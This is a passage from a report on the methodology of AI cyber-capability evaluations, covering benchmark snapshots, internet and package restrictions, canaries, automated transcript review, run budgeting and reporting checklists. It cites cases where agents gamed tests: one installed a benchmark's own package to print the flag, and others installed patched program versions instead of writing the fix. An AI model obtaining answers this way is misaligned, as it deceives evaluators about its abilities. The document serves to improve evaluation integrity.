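Irregular records the exact challenges, software versions, goals, settings and scoring rules in a dated *snapshot*. Some challenges use the latest version of a program, while others use an older version with a known flaw, which Irregular marks as a different kind of test. Two models that attempt the same snapshot at the same time face the same systems, so their scores are comparable.

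The snapshot freezes the software but not what the public knows about it. Suppose one model is tested on a snapshot in June, a researcher publishes one of the flaws in August, and a second model is tested on the same snapshot in September. The second model might find the published flaw online or have it in its training data. Irregular therefore says that the June and September results are not comparable. To measure progress over time, evaluators would have to run the older model again in September, but as with live competitions, that model may have been retired.

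Irregular reports that successive generations of models improved measurably on the benchmark and found new flaws in several real systems. It has not published scores showing the improvement, but has promised a more detailed report.

### Blocking and detecting lookups

Cutting off internet access stops models from looking up answers, but it also prevents legitimate work. When CAISI examined how models used the internet, it found that they most often installed software packages. They also read documentation and, in cryptography challenges, used an online database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but NIST says models in CAISI's cyber evaluations can install packages and visit a list of approved websites.

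Agents can still get answers by installing packages. In the web-search experiment by Lee and colleagues, one agent installed a Python package made for NYU CTF Bench, used it to load the challenge it was working on and printed the flag. CAISI also found models that installed newer versions of a program to get the fix they were supposed to write. Evaluators can prevent this by offering only approved packages in fixed versions, but they then have to predict which tools a good attacker would want.

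Many existing benchmarks have weaker protection. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for vulnerability repair and found none that enforced a network-level block. Six kept the project's full version history, where a model with a command line can find the official repair without going online. Deleting the history has little downside, although a developer doing the same job would normally have it.

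Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be harder to break into than the target, or a skilled model will attack the environment instead. They propose testing this by telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget of, say, $10,000. If it fails, the environment is probably secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. They also recommend *canaries*, unique hidden values that an honest solver has no reason to see. If a canary appears in a model's output, the model has accessed data it shouldn't have.

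Clear rules help too, as the warnings in Dreadnode's experiment showed, but they can be too strict. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further details of the vulnerability. The new ones explicitly allow models to download the target's source code, as human researchers do, but still forbid published exploits and detailed analyses. Another new rule counts a run as a failure if the model causes the required damage without using the specified flaw. This makes the score a better measure of skill with that flaw, but it excludes successes that would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to take the website offline.

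Somebody still has to check whether models follow the rules. CAISI's automated review combines the judgements of several language models. CAISI started with criteria that flagged too much, because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but evaluators may never notice a missed case. It narrowed the criteria afterwards. The automated reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. But every extra copy of a solution could leak, so NIST suggests that benchmark makers might share solutions only on request.

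Publishing transcripts lets outsiders repeat the check. CAISI had been running a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only from their transcripts.

### How to divide 400 runs

An evaluator with time for 400 runs can run a few tasks many times each or many tasks once each. The table uses the success probabilities from the invented 40-task benchmark and assumes that longer task lists have the same mix of easy, medium-difficulty and hard tasks. The standard deviations are in percentage points.

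| Division of 400 runs | Claim about similar tasks | Claim about the tasks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Running as many different tasks as possible is best for a claim about similar tasks, because all three plans leave the same amount of run-to-run variance in the score.

The extra tasks must also come from additional repositories. If the 400 tasks came from only eight repositories and results within a repository had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be 9.6 points instead of 2.4. That is higher than with 40 independent tasks run ten times each.

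The advice changes if the claim concerns a fixed list, for example whether a new version of a model does better than the old one on the same 40 tasks. Adding new tasks would change what is being measured, so the whole budget should go into repeats. If the fixed list has 400 tasks, the evaluator should run each one once before repeating any, because running a random 40 ten times each would leave a standard deviation of about 5.6 points in the score.

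It also changes if new tasks are expensive. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) describes a benchmark of real systems in which each vulnerability needs at least one attack, a patch and a program that verifies the attack. A post by the Stanford AI Lab calls adding tasks highly labour-intensive, since the researchers first have to install libraries and set up and fill databases. If V is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and W is the average run-to-run variance of a single result, the best number of runs per task is

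K = √[(W/V) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)].

In the example, V is 0.126 and W is 0.109. If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, K is about 9. At that price, a budget worth 4,400 runs would pay for 40 tasks with ten runs each, and the standard deviation would be 5.8 points. With one run per task, it would pay for only 43 tasks, and the standard deviation would be 7.4 points. If a new task costs as much as five runs, K is about 2. When tasks are cheaper to build, as with the method Shi and colleagues use, it is therefore better to build more of them and run each one fewer times.

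Evaluators rarely know V and W in advance, but they can estimate them from an earlier test. In NIST's guide to statistical models for AI evaluations, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how such a model can divide the variance between its sources.

An evaluator who also wants a rough idea of the model's consistency could run 320 tasks once and then repeat a random 20 of them four more times, which still takes 400 runs. The standard deviation of the score for similar tasks rises only from 2.4 to about 2.7 points.

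Evaluators may not be able to afford any of these plans on the most demanding tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 400 runs would cost about $67,000, not including transcript review. In that case, evaluators will have to accept a few runs and a wide interval.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

Paired comparisons need the result for each task but no extra runs. Even an evaluator with private tasks could publish these results under neutral labels such as "task 17", so that others could calculate paired differences between models without learning what the tasks were. The tasks and their labels would have to stay the same from one report to the next.

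Human solving times are a good basis for choosing a set of hard tasks, but they are expensive to measure. Irregular's difficulty bands are cheaper, and it assigns them before any model runs, but they rest on estimates that may be wrong. Whichever method evaluators use, they should write down the list of tasks and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise they could change the list or add runs until the result looked interesting.

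Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to report the worst result and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average. This would be useful to a company that plans to rely on an agent for security. But the worst result tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so evaluators need to report the number of runs with it.

### What to report

CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft recommends canary strings for detecting contamination, fixed budgets (such as 500,000 weighted tokens) and a record of settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. Fixed budgets make comparisons fairer, but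 a budget that small would hide much of what recent models can do in long cyber tasks.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of AI agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other guides.

Le and colleagues propose a checklist for vulnerability repair that covers the exact instructions, the tools and network access, the origin of the code and how the evaluators cleaned it, the definition of success, and an analysis of the failures. These items would have exposed many of the problems with lookup and faulty graders. But the checklist leaves out the number of runs and any measure of uncertainty.

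The table below combines the safeguards into a minimum report.

| Threat | What to report | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Task selection | inclusion rule and when the makers fixed it; number of tasks after each stage; score with and without excluded tasks | how far the exclusions could have moved the score |
| Training-data contamination | publication date of each task's solution; the model's knowledge cutoff and release date | how many solutions the model could have seen |
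| Solution lookup | network access and rules; method of transcript review; pass rate and clean solve rate | how many successes may depend on a published answer |
| Run-to-run variance | runs per task; counting rule; settings and limits; number of service errors | whether luck in the runs could explain a difference |
| Small samples | number of tasks and repositories; result for each task; interval; how and when the evaluators chose the hard set | whether a few tasks carry the conclusion |
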